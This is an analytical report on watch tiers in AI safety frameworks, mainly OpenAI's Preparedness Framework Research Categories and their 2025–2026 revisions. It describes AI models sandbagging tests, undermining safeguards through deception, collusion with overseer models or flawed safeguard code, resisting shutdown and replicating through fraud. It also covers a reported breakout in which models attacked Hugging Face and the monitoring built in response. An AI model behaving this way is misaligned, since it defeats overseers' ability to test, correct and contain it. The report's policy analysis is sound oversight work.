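# Watch-list tiers in AI developers' safety frameworks: how risks enter, move up and drop out

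## What a watch tier is and how to judge one

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it must do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through its other safety work.

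Some AI developers' safety frameworks include a watch tier, a list of risks that the developer names and undertakes to study but for which it sets no capability level that would require it to act. These risks fall between those the developer tests for at each major release and those its framework leaves out. OpenAI has the clearest example. In April 2025 it put five capabilities on a list of Research Categories, below its three Tracked Categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). Google DeepMind has treated manipulation and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as exploratory risks. Anthropic has kept a list of capabilities to investigate, including cyber operations.

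A developer may use a watch tier to prepare for a risk that scientists don't yet understand well, so that tests and safeguards exist by the time models become dangerous. It may also leave a risk there for years, appearing to address it while taking on few obligations. Telling which is happening requires checking both the written rules and what happened to individual risks.

### From a named risk to a required safeguard

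Full tracking follows a set order, as OpenAI's biological and chemical category shows. The developer first names the risk, in this case the use of a model to help make a biological or chemical weapon. It then writes a threat model, which explains how the capability could lead to a specific severe harm. In OpenAI's threat model, a model can widen access to expert knowledge and help with laboratory work, so people who previously lacked the expertise to make a known agent might manage it. Terror attacks by non-state actors would then become more likely and more frequent.

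A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers required safeguards. OpenAI has two in each category, High and Critical. A model reaches High in the biological category if it can give "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts only help beyond what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

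The developer then needs evidence of how close a given model is to the threshold. OpenAI uses tests that domain experts wrote for five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions concern how to troubleshoot a laboratory process. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for instance to order precursor materials online. Because an attacker would try to get round the model's refusals, the company runs these tests on a version that almost never refuses. It sets in advance a score on its automated tests that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can commission slower work, such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators.

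The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework. SAG can depart from the scores after weighing how sound the tests were and any other evidence. If it finds that the model has reached High, OpenAI must have strong security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For example, it might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor use and block offenders, or restrict access to people it trusts. SAG then recommends for or against release. OpenAI's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. For a model at Critical in biology, the written rule is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

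### What a release must satisfy

A risk can be fully tracked, watched or absent, and its status determines what the developer must do before it releases a model.

A fully tracked risk has a threat model, thresholds, regular tests, and safeguards tied to the thresholds. OpenAI reserves this status for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It tests for these risks before any release that could plausibly cross a threshold for which it has no safeguards yet, and it publishes information about the results for major releases. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High threshold outside the company until the safeguards are sufficient, and a model that reaches Critical also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

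These rules had practical consequences in 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated its model Astra as the first to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity because, given suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. OpenAI released the model two days later. It reports in *Safety overview* (2026) that by then it had isolated its internal systems more strictly, encrypted the model's checkpoints (saved copies from training), extended its monitoring and added an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

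Most of a developer's obligations for a watched risk concern its research programme rather than individual releases. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for its Research Categories and reviewing the findings, but it has set no High or Critical threshold for any of them. Its disclosure rules require test results for each Tracked Category but not for Research Categories. A watched capability can still affect a release indirectly. If a model is already at High in cybersecurity, for example, evidence from the watch tier can change what OpenAI has to show about its safeguards.

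If a risk is absent from a framework, the framework sets no conditions on a release because of it, although other company policies may. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle it outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objected to the removal because persuasion was "not even a Research Category". The complaint depends on watched status being worth having. That status does give a risk a named place in the policy, a standing commitment to research and an internal reviewer, all of which persuasion lost under the framework.

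### The "unknown unknowns" workstream of 2023

OpenAI had a procedure for identifying untracked risks before it had a list of them. The first edition of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It described these categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and provided for a workstream to identify and add new categories of catastrophic risk as they emerged, which it called "unknown unknowns".

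OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team to follow new research, watch for misuse of released models, and argue for a new category when it found grounds for one. A proposal had to contain the new wording for the framework and a summary of the evidence for and against the change. The team was to include it in a monthly report to SAG, the leadership and the board, though the SAG chair, the leadership or the board could change the interval. SAG would assess the proposal's merits, its chair would forward it with draft next steps, and the leadership would decide, though the board could reverse the decision. For a severe risk that developed quickly, the team could ask for a fast track.

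However, OpenAI listed no candidate risks, so nobody outside the company could tell from the framework which ones the team was studying, or whether it had considered and rejected any. The same document includes a sample of the Scorecard, a planned table of OpenAI's current risk ratings. The sample has a row for unknown unknowns, rated "Low" both before and after safeguards. OpenAI marked every value in the sample as purely illustrative, but it sketched tests that might support the rating for each of the four named categories and none for unknown unknowns. A company cannot test for a risk it has not identified, so a "Low" in that row could have meant little more than that nobody had found anything yet.

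The April 2025 edition names the watched risks but drops the monthly report. OpenAI undertakes only to review the findings on each Research Category "periodically". The term "unknown unknowns" is also gone, and OpenAI does not mention the workstream in its log of changes. It instead describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. Three of the five risks on the new list (long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and nuclear and radiological capabilities) came out of categories that OpenAI had tracked in 2023. OpenAI therefore filled its first named watch tier largely by moving risks down from the tracked tier rather than by discovering new ones.

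According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which was to do the searching, in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team remains. OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. None of the nine posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page dated 7 October to 9 November 2026 is a new edition of the framework.

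### Four questions to ask of a watch tier

Developers use different names and layouts for their watch tiers, but one can ask the same things of each.

1. What puts a risk on the list? A developer may list a risk because its threat model is unfinished, because nobody can yet measure it well, or because it matters mainly through its effect on other risks. The reason for entry usually indicates what would have to change before the risk could leave.
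2. What duties follow? The developer may bind itself to do research, to run tests, to publish findings or to add safeguards. A duty to test every new model is much easier for outsiders to check than a duty to invest in better tests.
3. Who reviews the entry, and when? It helps to know whether a named body does the review, whether there is a date for it, and whether the people who decide on releases can set the result aside.
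4. What moves the entry up or off? It can go up to full tracking or out of the framework altogether. The developer may have described the evidence that would justify either move, or it may have left the matter to its own discretion.

By these standards, the 2023 workstream was strong on review, with its monthly report and its route up to the board. It was weak on the grounds for moving a risk, because OpenAI explained how the company would process a proposal for a new category but stated no standard that the evidence had to meet.

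### On-ramps and parking lots

An on-ramp is a watch tier whose entries have a stated exit condition. The developer measures entries against that condition and moves them when they meet it. A parking lot is a watch tier whose entries have no exit condition or dated review and stay where they are even when the evidence about them changes. Few real tiers will fit either description fully, so it is more useful to look for particular signs.

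| What to look at | Sign of an on-ramp | Sign of a parking lot |
|---|---|---|
| Exit condition | The developer has published what would move the entry up or off | There is no condition, or it is too vague for anyone to check |
| Measurement | The developer publishes repeated results that bear on the condition | There are no results, or they have no connection with a decision |
| Review | A named body reviews the entry by a known date and the outcome is public | The developer promises review at unspecified times and reports no outcome |
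| Response to new evidence | The developer moves the entry or explains why it will not | The entry stays as it was and the developer gives no reason |

The time a risk spends in a watch tier is weak evidence by itself of whether the tier is an on-ramp or a parking lot. A risk can stay on an on-ramp for years if the developer keeps testing for it and models keep falling short of the condition for moving up. A developer can also publish plenty of research on a risk in a parking lot without that research ever affecting a decision. The best evidence is how the developer responds when the facts change, for instance when a model passes a test that earlier models failed, or when an incident outside the laboratory reveals an ability that the developer had treated as remote.

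A demotion from full tracking to the watch tier doesn't show whether risks can move back up. A removal is consistent with the tier being an on-ramp only if the developer said beforehand what would justify it and then applied that condition. When a law forces a developer to take up a risk, the move is due mostly to the law rather than to the developer's own rules for the tier.

Promotion may be the wrong thing to expect of some entries. Sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety or capability test than in real conditions, does not directly cause mass casualties, but it makes the tests for other risks misleading. OpenAI likewise lists some Research Categories because progress in them could undermine the safeguards on tracked risks, even though they may cause no direct harm. A fair test of such an entry is whether findings about it change how the developer tests or protects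 its models in the tracked categories. If they do, the entry is useful even if it never gets its own thresholds.

A missing public record is the hardest evidence to interpret. OpenAI says it will share summaries of its findings on Research Categories "where feasible", and the reviews go to SAG internally. An entry with no public record may therefore have had a careful unpublished review or no review at all. Missing results are some evidence that a tier is a parking lot, but weaker evidence than a published result that warranted a decision but led to none.

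## OpenAI's written rules for its Research Categories

OpenAI published the rules for its watch tier on 15 April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The rules first list the tests a risk must pass before the company fully tracks it. A risk that does not pass them all can still become a Research Category if it could cause or contribute to severe harm.

### Five criteria for full tracking

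OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which draw in part on Meta's safety framework:

1. Plausible: it is possible to identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to a severe harm, with frontier AI as the enabling factor.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build tests, or adopt other people's, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
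3. Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, for that cost or through that kind of actor with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

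The comparison with 2021 covers both whether a harm was possible and how much it would have cost to cause. For example, a fraud that a human gang could have run in 2021 would not be net new if it costs the same now, but it might be if it costs a hundredth as much.

Unlike the other criteria, such as whether a harm is severe or irremediable, measurability depends partly on OpenAI's own effort, because someone has to build a good test. A dangerous capability could therefore stay below full tracking because nobody had funded the research needed to test for it. Outsiders can help, since OpenAI counts tests it adopts as well as those it builds.

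The criteria also leave OpenAI some discretion. OpenAI writes that when it finds a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to monitor that risk in one tier or the other, and it doesn't commit to listing every such risk. However, it also writes that it treats a capability as tracked if the criteria are met, which sounds automatic.

### The five entries and their responses

OpenAI gives two reasons for making a capability a Research Category instead of a Tracked Category. Some capabilities need more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cause no direct harm, but progress in them could undermine the safeguards that OpenAI relies on for its Tracked Categories. OpenAI gives a definition and a "potential response" for each of the five Research Categories.

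| Research Category | Definition | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long sequence of actions, undirected by a human, that is enough to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, including by manipulating people where necessary | Require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is at High or Critical in any Tracked Category; decide later how the capability should affect governance |
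| Sandbagging | The ability and propensity to respond to safety or capability tests in a way that differs significantly from performance in real conditions | Use a testing method that overcomes the sandbagging, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true results |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources to maintain and expand its own operations, and committing crimes that together cause severe harm, on instruction or on its own initiative, without also using capabilities from the Tracked Categories | Convert it to a Tracked Category |
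| Undermining safeguards | The ability and propensity to act against the safeguards placed on the model, for example by deception, by colluding with the models that oversee it, or by planting flaws in safeguard code | If the model is at High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require the case for its safeguards to hold up against the behaviour found |
| Nuclear and radiological | Giving meaningful extra help to create a radiological threat, or enabling or greatly speeding up the development of or access to a nuclear threat, while remaining undetected | Strengthen safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government |

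OpenAI doesn't say which of the two reasons applies to each entry, but the definitions make most of them easy to sort. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards matter because they affect tests and protections elsewhere. Autonomous replication is defined as including severe harm, so it must be on the list because the research is unfinished. Nuclear capabilities must be there for the same reason, since OpenAI cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. Long-range autonomy fits both reasons, because OpenAI considers its threat model immature and expects the capability to make a model with strong hacking skills harder to contain.

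Autonomous replication is the only Research Category whose listed response is promotion to a Tracked Category. For most of the others, OpenAI would change how it tests or protects models in the existing Tracked Categories. The response to sandbagging needs no threshold. If a model scored 40% on a biology test and researchers found that it had held back and could have scored as much as 70%, OpenAI could judge it on the higher figure. However, OpenAI calls all five responses "potential", and readers disagree about whether the one for long-range autonomy is binding.

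### How Model Autonomy became three categories

Two of the Research Categories, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, came from Model Autonomy, a category OpenAI tracked in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI divided Model Autonomy into three, moved these two to the research list, and kept the third, AI self-improvement, as a Tracked Category.

OpenAI used its own criteria to justify its treatment of self-improvement. It called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, because AI capabilities could accelerate quickly in a way that people would struggle to follow. It added that its tests for self-improvement differ from those for long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. It wrote that the threat models for those two abilities were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny of full tracking, though both could qualify later.

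There is a good case for separating the three abilities, because a single rating would obscure differences between models. One model could be an excellent research engineer but unable to keep itself running outside the laboratory, while a weaker researcher might be good at renting servers and hiding on them. But OpenAI could have separated the abilities and kept thresholds for each. Because it moved two of them down to the Research Categories, it no longer had to set thresholds for them or report on them at major releases.

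OpenAI's remark about testing also suggests that some tests for the demoted abilities already existed. If so, the obstacle was more the lack of a convincing account of how those abilities would lead to severe harm than a complete lack of measurement.

### Autonomous replication against the five criteria

The definition of autonomous replication excludes harm that a model does with capabilities OpenAI already tracks. A model that spread across the internet by hacking, helped to make a biological weapon or redesigned itself would belong to another category. The definition would still cover something like a model that copies itself to rented servers, pays for them through fraud or extortion, evades attempts to switch it off, and grows until the total harm from its crimes is severe.

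One can describe that chain of events, so the risk is arguably plausible. The last step is the weakest, because it is harder to explain in detail how fraud and extortion would kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars than how a cyberattack might. The same problem makes the severity criterion harder to meet. OpenAI has written severe harm into the definition, but the criterion requires a plausible threat model that leads to that harm.

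The risk looks net new, because OpenAI's comparison takes account of who or what the threat actor is. Computer worms could copy themselves long before 2021, but none could earn money and run an expanding criminal business by itself. The harm is less clearly irremediable. The damage would probably build up over time, so it would qualify only if people had no feasible way to stop it. Hosting companies would provide a remedy if they could identify the copies and shut them down, but there might be none if the copies ran on machines that nobody could find.

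Measurement is the most obvious difficulty. A developer can test parts of the capability, such as whether a model can rent a server or install a copy of itself. But OpenAI's criterion also requires the results to closely track the potential for severe harm, and nobody can show that they do without first working out which abilities the harm would require.

OpenAI doesn't say which criterion autonomous replication fails, only that the threat model is immature. The unmet criterion is most likely measurability, since OpenAI's general explanation for such entries is that they need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. But an immature threat model also leaves the risk's plausibility and severity in doubt. A well-designed test could qualify the risk for promotion if measurement is the obstacle, though it would not be enough if OpenAI doubts that the harm could ever be severe enough.

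The exclusion may also leave a gap between the two categories. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the exclusion applies to any use of hacking or only to hacking at the High level. If it applies to any use, a model that spread with the help of modest hacking skills would fall outside autonomous replication and below the threshold for cybersecurity.

OpenAI also does not explain what would lead it to convert a Research Category into a tracked one. Its response to undermining safeguards refers to a capability or propensity that it has discovered in a model. If conversion works the same way, OpenAI would start to track autonomous replication only once a model could already do it, which is late to begin writing thresholds and preparing safeguards. Alternatively, OpenAI could convert the category once the threat model and tests were ready. That would fit its stated aim of "maturing" research entries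 into tracked ones, but it has not made this a rule.

### The promised work and the route to a decision

For every Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat models further and to invest in rigorous evaluations, internally or with partners. It also promises to share summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible". OpenAI specifies no budget, staff or number of completed tests, so a single small study a year might satisfy these promises.

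The qualification about feasibility is reasonable for some categories. Secrecy laws restrict what anyone can publish about nuclear weapons, and a detailed public description of a sandbagging test could end up in the training data of a later model, which might then recognise the test. But OpenAI could probably publish at least a short account of its progress on each category.

OpenAI says it will periodically review the latest research on each category and give the results to SAG. SAG then considers whether the evidence is strong enough to recommend changing the company's internal practices or the framework. SAG's recommendation on a change to the framework goes through the same process as a release decision. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it and demand information, but only the board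 can reverse it. OpenAI also kept the 2023 fast track for severe risks that develop quickly.

OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's members and chair, can renew the members' one-year terms, and can decide without SAG's participation. SAG can therefore recommend that OpenAI promote a Research Category, but it cannot order the promotion or delay a decision until the promotion happens.

A review could still lead to changes without a promotion. If researchers found a new form of sandbagging, for instance, SAG could recommend changing the tests for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can request summaries of test results and of SAG's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. The public has no such right, so people outside the company might never learn of a useful review.

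### What the rules leave out

OpenAI gives no date for reviewing any Research Category. It does promise to review the whole framework, and potentially update it, at least once a year, so a review was due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI could have kept that promise without changing the framework, and it did not promise to publish the outcome. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. This shows that the company still relied on the framework, but not whether anyone had reviewed the five Research Categories.

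The 2023 edition had no standard for full tracking. The five criteria now provide one, but OpenAI is not required to apply them at any particular time. Tracked Categories have preset test scores, but OpenAI has set no score, incident or outside finding that would require SAG to check whether a Research Category meets the criteria.

OpenAI has no explicit rule for demotion, though a tracked risk that stopped being measurable or net new would presumably no longer meet the criteria. OpenAI doesn't promise notice, a minimum period of tracking or new evidence before it demotes a category, and it has no rule for removing a Research Category from the list. In 2025 it announced its demotions and its reasons for them in the same document.

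Finally, the framework's release rules don't specifically cover Research Categories. Before each release that the framework covers, SAG receives a Capabilities Report, which compiles the results of automated tests for capability thresholds. Research Categories have no such thresholds. OpenAI's commitments on outside evaluation also refer to Tracked Categories. A finding about a Research Category could still become public in one indirect way, because OpenAI promises to publish any other information about a model's capabilities that was "decisive" in the decision to release it. If OpenAI delayed a model for sandbagging a biology test, it would probably have to publish that finding, but it might not have to if it released the model anyway.

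OpenAI has no duty to check before every release whether a model undermines safeguards, which weakens its potential responses. It can require stronger safeguards against such a model only if it discovers the behaviour.

### Outside readings and the case for flexible rules

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the Research Categories but found it unclear whether or when OpenAI would measure them. He noted that the disclosure rules omit long-range autonomy, even though it might be the crucial capability for triggering safeguards against a misaligned model. His main worry was that models would undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice. He thought OpenAI had no real plan for this and had not connected the relevant Research Category with its section on misaligned models.

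That criticism is largely fair. OpenAI does suggest that its testers could train an agent to be hostile and check whether the monitoring systems catch it. But it lists this only as an example method, and doesn't require it or link it to the Research Category.

Stein-Perlman also doubts that the written rules constrain OpenAI much. In the 2023 edition, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations, a promise he says it ignored. Under the 2025 rules, outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, which he considers weaker but more honest. He expects the leadership to do what it wants and doesn't expect SAG or the board to stop it. If he is right, a fixed review date for Research Categories would achieve little by itself, though it would give outsiders a more specific promise to check than "periodically" does.

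Coggins and colleagues were more critical in their 2025 paper *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They examined which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and compared its coverage with a large public catalogue of AI risks. They concluded that OpenAI asks for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and leaves its chief executive free to release dangerous systems. Coverage is low partly because many of the catalogued risks would never kill thousands of people and so don't meet the framework's severity bar. The rules clearly support the point about the chief executive, because they let the leadership accept any remaining risk. The point applies even more strongly to Research Categories, which have no thresholds for the leadership to override.

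The case for loose rules comes mainly from OpenAI. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) called the framework a "living document" and said it was preparing a revision based on real-world testing, expert feedback and new research. It used the same phrase when it published the revision in April. Some rules in the first edition did need changing. OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium risk levels because they had played no part in its practical work. It also stopped judging safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method it now considers flawed.

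A threshold for a poorly understood risk could fail in the same way. Staff might spend months measuring the wrong ability, and a low score would be falsely reassuring. Compulsory tests also become more expensive as a company releases models more often. OpenAI makes a related argument in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance from May 2026. It writes that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect OpenAI's evolving practices, which may go beyond what the law requires. A company that expected every research interest to become a duty might list fewer of them.

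These are good reasons not to write thresholds too early, but much weaker reasons to avoid fixed dates and public reporting. OpenAI could promise to review each Research Category every six months and publish a paragraph on the result without committing to any threshold. It has set a regular schedule before, in the 2023 edition of its framework, which provided for a monthly internal report on proposed new categories.

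### Who does the research

OpenAI doesn't assign the Research Categories to a named team or official. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) described a job listing for a head of preparedness, whose duties would include developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. A Research Category would need much of this work before it could be promoted.

A dispute later arose over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. Constantin reports that both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams have taken responsibility for areas including biology and cybersecurity. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

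Those three areas match the Tracked Categories, and the spokesperson named nobody responsible for the Research Categories. This is only weak evidence that nobody is, because it comes from a short reply to a journalist. The person in charge of self-improvement might also cover autonomous replication. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are more likely to be overlooked when work is divided by subject, because they affect the tests and protections in all three areas but belong to none of them. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI replied that all three leaders report to the same person, which partly addresses that concern.

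### The rewrite announced in August 2026

Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework on 18 August. The announcement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In the April 2025 edition of the framework, OpenAI had replaced the categories, revised the thresholds and created the watch tier. Constantin (2026) overlooks that edition in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which dates most of the framework to December 2023.

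In its own post, OpenAI called for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, but gave no publication date for it. The post did not mention the Research Categories, but it announced safeguards against some of the behaviour on the research list. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which look for attempts to defeat safeguards, among other things. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem, and estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run models where it applies.

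OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. It thus set a standing requirement, based on general capability, to address the danger of models undermining safeguards, and did so without promoting the Research Category. This may protect better in practice than promotion would have. But OpenAI attributed the urgency to the Hugging Face incident, early evidence about Astra's cyber capability and rapid progress in its research, not to a periodic review of the watch tier.

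OpenAI continued to use the existing framework after the announcement. On 1 September it applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to Astra. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. OpenAI wrote that SAG "may" review its determinations, whereas under the 2025 rules SAG reviews every release that the framework covers. The new wording might mean that SAG has a smaller role, or only that OpenAI now holds more reviews than SAG needs to see.

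Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they wanted the first threshold to prioritize how well people can monitor a model. The proposal did not change the status of any Research Category.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to the April 2025 edition by early December 2026, so the five Research Categories remain in force as written. A framework that covers both training and deployment could require every advanced model to pass checks for long-range autonomy, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which would make separate entries for them unnecessary. OpenAI has not announced whether it plans to do this.

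## Two changes at OpenAI in 2025: nuclear risk moved down and persuasion moved out

In December 2023 OpenAI fully tracked both nuclear risk and persuasion. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats formed one category, and persuasion formed another. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category, both before and after safeguards. It committed to releasing a model only if its ratings after safeguards were Medium or lower, and to continuing its development only if those ratings were High or lower.

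In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk down to its Research Categories and removed persuasion from the framework. It had already published test results on both, so outsiders can compare its reasons for the changes with what it had been able to measure.

### The levels OpenAI had set

A model reached the Medium level for CBRN risk if it gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, for example by supplying tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down). It reached High if it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI thought that a model able to help people with basic training would call for drastic action, especially in biology and chemistry, where the materials are easier to obtain. So OpenAI tracked nuclear risk in 2023 even though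 it already knew that nuclear weapons posed greater physical obstacles.

The persuasion levels compared a model's output with human efforts. Low meant the output was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, and Medium meant it matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. High meant it had the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The main concern was that a model could produce strong persuasion for almost nothing, when it normally takes a lot of human work. In a worked example, OpenAI said it would reduce a High model's risk to Medium before release and secure the model against theft, including by foreign disinformation groups.

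### What the nuclear tests measured

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, an early 2025 report on that model's tests and safeguards, describes three nuclear and radiological tests. In the most realistic one, ten experts held free-form conversations with a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The data company Scale recruited the experts, who went through screening, learned the framework's risk levels and took a 20-question quiz on them. They then looked for ways the model could help someone create a weapon, and rated each conversation.

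The experts held 123 conversations with the model and rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and 8 High. Several other experts reviewed the eight High ratings and lowered all of them to Medium or Low. When OpenAI gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the version with safeguards, its answers were all rated Low, and most were refusals.

About 44% of the conversations were therefore at Medium on the first rating, which by OpenAI's definition meant meaningful help for people who were already experts. Overall, OpenAI believed the model could not meaningfully assist in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon, but only in reference to the version with safeguards. The experts judged how useful an answer seemed, without a comparison group working from ordinary sources. OpenAI had sketched such a comparison in a 2023 sample scorecard, in which professionals and students in several fields, including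 nuclear science, attempted a task with either a search engine alone or a search engine and a model.

The other two tests were sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering subjects such as reactor physics, enrichment and the detection of nuclear material. On these, o3-mini did about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o1. The second had 87 harder questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, for instance about improvised devices and the theft of radioactive sources from hospitals or industry. On these, o3-mini did about 10% worse than o1.

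In February 2025, OpenAI reported results on the same two question sets for deep research, an early version of its o3 model optimised for browsing the web. Deep research had the highest score on the harder set, at 74%, and beat o1 by 3% on the engineering set. It could not have found the answers by browsing, because OpenAI had kept the questions off the internet. Every model except the older GPT-4o scored about the same on the engineering set, so that test did little to distinguish recent models.

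In both reports, OpenAI warned that it had used no classified information, which limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

### OpenAI's reasons and the five criteria

OpenAI gave three reasons for moving nuclear and radiological risk to the watch tier: much of the necessary expertise is classified, the physical barriers are high, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI did not match these reasons to its five criteria for full tracking, but each bears mainly on a different one.

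The secrecy of the expertise affects whether the risk is net new, meaning impossible on the same terms without frontier AI. A model that repeats public facts about weapon design adds little, but one that supplied the secret expertise would add a great deal, because people without security clearance cannot look it up. Secrecy makes a model less likely to have learned this expertise from its training data, but the risk could still be net new if a model worked it out.

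Physical barriers affect how plausible the risk is. Even with excellent advice, a group can't build a bomb without fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion). OpenAI also mentioned specialised equipment and ballistics. In its February report, it added that the facilities for enriching and reprocessing nuclear material are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. These barriers are a strong argument against a threat model in which a small group builds a bomb with a chatbot's help. The argument is weaker for a government that has the material and facilities but lacks some of the know-how.

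It is weaker still for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They need no fissile material, and hospitals and industry use radioactive sources. Their severity is more doubtful. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, so it gives priority to research on nuclear risks. A radiological attack might kill few people and still cause enormous economic damage if it contaminated a city centre. OpenAI listed the two risks together, although a nuclear attack is hard to carry out and a radiological one may not be severe enough to qualify. Evidence that settled one of these doubts would not settle the other.

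The need for a classified setting affects how well a company can measure nuclear risk. If the hardest steps in making a weapon are secret, a test that leaves them out could overstate or understate the risk. A model might do well on every public question but fail at the step where most real attempts fail, or it might have worked out something dangerous that the company's testers can't recognise because they aren't allowed to know it.

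OpenAI did not argue that nuclear weapons fail the remaining criteria, and a nuclear explosion would plainly cause severe and immediate harm. OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological risk after introducing a stricter standard for full tracking and judging that the risk did not meet it. No new fact about nuclear weapons explains the change, because all three of OpenAI's reasons were already true in December 2023.

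### Was partial measurement enough?

The o3-mini and deep research results show that OpenAI could measure part of the risk. Biology remained a Tracked Category even though OpenAI's tests for it are also partial. They rely heavily on written questions, and OpenAI acknowledged in the o3-mini card that creating a biological threat also takes hands-on laboratory skills that models could not replace.

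There are good reasons to treat biological and nuclear risk differently. OpenAI could compare a model's biology scores with those of human specialists. On one set of questions about practical know-how, o3-mini scored 68% before safeguards, against 80% for the experts' consensus answers. OpenAI discussed its models' nuclear scores only in relation to each other. It can also commission laboratory studies with harmless organisms to check whether a good written score in biology predicts practical success. A private company has no comparable way to check whether a good score on nuclear questions predicts progress towards a bomb.

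Partial tests could still have been useful in a tracked category. A model that does badly on public nuclear engineering is unlikely to help much with the secret parts, so a low score is some reassurance. A high score would not prove danger, but OpenAI could have kept running the tests it had and set a score above which it would ask government experts for a full assessment. Under the 2025 rules, it no longer has to run the tests before a release.

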